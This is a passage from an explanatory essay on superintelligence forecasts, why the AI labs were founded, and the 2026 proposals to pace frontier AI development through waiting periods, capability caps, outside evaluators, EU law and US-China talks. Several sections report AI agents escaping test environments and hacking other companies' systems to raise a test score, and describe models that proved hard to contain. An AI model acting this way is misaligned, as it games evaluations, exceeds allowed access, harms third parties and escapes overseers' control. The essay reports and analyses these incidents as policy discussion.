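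Moore's law also gave futurists a model for the rest of history. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace this kind of extrapolation to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 turned the growth of coal production into a general law of acceleration. He later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated from chips instead. He accepted that each technology's progress eventually levels off, but argued that a faster-improving technology always follows, and he expected people to merge with AI in the mid-2040s.

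In 1993 the computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued that superintelligent machines would be so valuable that people would do anything to build them first. Fisher and Severini point out that believing this itself creates pressure to build them first. Someone who expects the first superintelligence to decide everything can't accept coming second, as they could if they expected AI to be one more useful product.

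### Why the laboratories exist

Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence under Hutter. In 2010 he co-founded DeepMind, one of the first companies that set out to build superintelligence, with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference on the singularity organised by Yudkowsky's institute, so people who wanted to warn the world about superintelligence helped DeepMind.

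OpenAI began as a response to DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so somebody other than Google should do it first. They announced OpenAI that December. The email, which became public years later in a lawsuit between them, is better evidence of Altman's reasons than a mission statement would be, because he wrote it in private.

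Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the risk of disaster from AI depends on what developers and societies choose to do, so he never saw the odds as fixed. His argument resembles MacKenzie and Wajcman's. Amodei hoped to start a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copied Anthropic's safety practices to avoid losing staff to it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic. He admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that a safety-minded company that takes the lead speeds up the whole field.

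All three companies started because their founders thought somebody would build very powerful AI and wanted to influence how. Each new laboratory then gave the others another rival. AI might not have arrived much later without them, since Google already had the money, the chips and many of the best researchers.

By late October 2026, five large American technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, mostly on data centres and related costs, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web. Most of those investments could pay off without a takeoff, because the same data centres serve ordinary customers. But some companies have promised investors much more than better chatbots. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic described a potential market of $30 trillion while preparing to sell shares to the public. That figure makes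 sense only if AI takes over a large share of the world's paid work. As van Lente would expect, a company that raises money on such a promise has to keep trying to fulfil it.

### What researchers expect

In August and September 2025, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 leading AI researchers. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Researchers at the leading companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep more of the most capable systems for their own use.

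In late 2023, AI Impacts ran a much larger survey of 2,778 researchers and asked some of them about the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Slightly more than half gave the argument at least about an even chance of being broadly right, compared with half in 2016. Researchers' views had hardly changed in seven years, even though ChatGPT was released in that time, so the current boom didn't create the belief.

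The respondents' dates deserve less trust than their general opinions. In the 2023 survey, the typical forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date for the same probability was 2116. A government or investor who plans around one of these dates is partly relying on the wording of a survey question.

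Company staff see models that nobody else can use, so they may disagree with academics because staff know more. But people who expect an intelligence explosion are also more likely to want to work at these companies, and the staff's shares are worth more if others expect one too. Twenty-five interviews cannot show how much each of these factors contributes to the divide.

### A political story that might also be true

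Some critics think superintelligence is mainly a political narrative. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, argues that vague talk of superintelligence serves the interests of technology companies and makes speculative dangers seem urgent. Grba also complains that writers on the subject neglect present inequalities of power, and that Bostrom treated superintelligence as obviously plausible without explaining how anyone would create it. Fisher and Severini, who are milder critics, think people who disagree about advanced AI mostly disagree about how history works. They would like governments to consult others besides technical experts.

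These critics are right that the belief has social causes and that some of the people who promote it benefit from it. But the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. Chip companies had a commercial interest in predicting that chips would keep getting denser, and they were right for decades. The critics' argument also applies to people who dismiss the danger, since a company that wants to avoid regulation gains if the public thinks the fear is exaggerated.

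A suspicious origin is a good reason to discount a claim that has no other support. Good's argument had little other support in 1965, but it has more now, including METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before. This evidence falls well short of proving that a takeoff will happen, but critics have to address it directly rather than only point out who benefits from the claim.

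Karpf makes a different criticism, which would hold even if the danger were real. He argues that the company winning the race should not decide how fast everyone develops AI. He agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, and insists that nothing about AI's future is inevitable.

### The laboratories ask for brakes

Calls to restrain AI development go back several years. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for at least six months. In 2026 the leading laboratories themselves called for a slower pace. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies' systems. The agents were trying to get a better score on a test of hacking skills, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's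 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused its training, and Altman said the industry might have to slow down to give society time to prepare.

A week later, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and legal tools that a slowdown would need, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI backed the request as a company, in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

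On September 12, Amodei published a first essay calling for a slower pace. The four biggest laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). On September 29, at the White House, they signed an accord promising to police themselves.

The table separates what people have proposed, what they have promised, and what the law requires, as of December 5, 2026.

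| Measure | Status | Acts mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for an international slowdown (the July statement) | Proposal | Pace |
| The White House accord | Promise | Control |
| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next | Proposal | Pace |
| Anthropic's own 14-day wait and six-week delay | Promise | Pace |
| Anthropic's transfer of staff to safety work | Under way | Direction |
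| OpenAI's shared limits on how capable AI may be | Proposal | Pace and control |
| Outside evaluators inside laboratories | Company agreements | Control |
| The European Union's AI Act | Binding | Adoption, and some control |
| American and Chinese statements on human control | Promise, partly unwritten | Control |
| Local measures against data centres | Local law, varying by place | Pace, through the supply of chips |

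### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, contains a draft plan for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists its five parts. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models and could block their training or release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies could not proceed with models that passed set capability levels without matching improvements in safety. The newest idea is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much stronger model to help build its successor.

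The waiting period targets the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. It would give people time to examine each model before it influenced the next one. In growth models, a minimum time for each round of the loop limits how fast progress can become, but under Amodei's plan the company could continue its research with older models in the meantime. The better those models already are, the less the wait would slow the company down.

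Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model to make future ones more capable, though safety researchers can use it immediately. It has also put off the first stage of training its next models from November until at least January, though no accident prompted the delay. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, on top of dozens who had already moved.

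Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also thinks they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Suppose each 75-day wait delayed American companies by the full 75 days, while Chinese companies carried on as before. A six-month lead would disappear during the third wait, and a one-year lead during the fifth. The real delay would be shorter if older models kept working, but this calculation helps explain why Amodei wants tighter limits on selling chips to China and rejects a complete pause. Dafoe's account of competition predicts this sort of compromise, in which a company accepts as much restraint as it thinks its competitive position allows.

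Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on news of the delay, after falling below their original price the week before. Investors may have welcomed the caution, expected new laws to protect the leading companies, or decided that six weeks hardly mattered. The delay is still evidence that a leading company can slow part of its own work for a short time. OpenAI says it also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment. Both delays resemble the biologists' pause before Asilomar, because they were short and the companies kept the technology.

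### Agreeing on what to measure

OpenAI wants laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. In its *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argue that competition alone should not decide how capable superintelligence becomes. A laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved.

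Such a rule needs a measure of capability, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests perplexity. This measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, in which it learns from an enormous collection of writing:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of pieces in a test passage, usually words or parts of words, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. If the model gives every correct piece a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better.

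Perplexity has an advantage over computing power as the basis for a cap, because perplexity also falls when researchers find better methods. A METR employee makes this point in a comment that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. In a software-driven explosion, most of the improvement would come from better methods, which a limit on chips alone would miss.

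Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own perplexity figures on December 4 but doubts that they are a sound basis for a limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that perplexity does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. He thinks the measure would be easy to game and that limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. Two models with the same perplexity could then differ greatly in what they can do.

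This is a serious objection, since recent models have improved most at tasks with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning works best. MacKenzie found the same problem in missile guidance, where the choice of what to measure affected what engineers built. A pacing rule based on perplexity would influence the direction of AI as well as its pace, possibly for the worse.

Even a perfect measure would not settle where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman do not answer these questions.

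### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that large laboratories can afford the fixed cost of compliance, while firms with many small, specialised models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

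Economists have found plenty of regulations that worked this way, so the suspicion is reasonable. But a law that covered only the frontier wouldn't apply to most of the firms Sacks mentions. The plan would do more to hinder a start-up about to catch up with the leaders. Legislators could reduce this problem by paying for the tests with public money or a charge on the largest companies. The leaders' motives justify examining their plan closely, but they don't show whether a waiting period would work.

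Sacks would rather make developers pay for harm after it happens. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, points out that the EU already has strict product liability rules, which take effect on December 9. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company good reason to make its products safer. Liability is less suited to a takeoff, because the most dangerous model may never become a product and the harm might be too great for any company to pay for.

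Neither side has got much from Washington. Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act when the laboratories first asked for regulation in September, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). There were still no new federal laws on AI eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. That may change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, has said AI regulation will be a priority, though any bill would normally still need Trump's signature.

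### Outsiders inside the laboratories

Evaluators have made more progress than legislators. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff the kind of access its employees have, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that SecureBio and Accenture also have evaluators there. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four groups, including METR and Apollo Research.

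These evaluators can learn what nobody could discover from a finished product, such as how much of a laboratory's research AI is doing. Anthropic has begun to publish some of this information itself. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of the company's research done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. If many laboratories reported such figures regularly, governments would have a better chance of noticing an acceleration early.

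The comparison with banks overstates the evaluators' power, though. Bank examiners have legal authority and the bank cannot send them away, while AI evaluators are there because the companies agreed to it. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require it to remove certain information, as it did with the October assessment. OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. No evaluator can order a company to stop training a model. Amodei's proposed law would give the government that power, which is a large part of the law's value.

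### Rules that already bind

The EU has the strongest powers now in force. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale, and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

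The investigations could show whether the law applies to the internal work at AI companies where a takeoff would begin. Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research covers this kind of internal testing, according to The Next Web. If they are right, the EU can control which models its citizens buy but has little say over the models that companies use to build the next ones. Otherwise, the EU may be able to influence how an American laboratory runs its experiments, because the laboratory wants access to European customers.

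American voters have acted on a different part of the process, the data centres. On November 3 they decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents mostly worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution. Few of them needed an opinion about superintelligence, so this restraint does not depend on belief in a takeoff.

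A company that loses a vote in one town can also evade it easily by building in another town or abroad. The votes could still slow the installation of new chips if enough places refused.

### Talks between the United States and China

A national speed limit would be easier to defend if China accepted one too. After a summit in September, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In November, Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account included a call for AI to remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed to keep people involved in all military decisions made with AI, but neither government put this in a written statement.

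These are promises about control, and neither country has agreed to slow down. An incident channel might still be useful, because two governments that believe they are in a race are likely to suspect the worst of an accident. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows the danger of going further without inspections. An agreement to limit training would need a way to check what is happening inside each country's data centres, and nobody has announced one.

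### Models that stay inside

On November 24, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees thought their companies' strongest models could not be released safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described models far more capable than any on sale. These models had been difficult and sometimes impossible to contain in internal tests. The sources were anonymous, and staff who want a slowdown have a reason to talk to reporters, but Amodei confirmed some of the report in his essay a week later.

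Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, sell only limited products based on them, or stop training stronger ones. Keeping models internal looks cautious and would protect the public from criminals who might misuse them. But an internal model could still be used to develop its successor, where fewer outsiders could see it. Anthropic itself told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.
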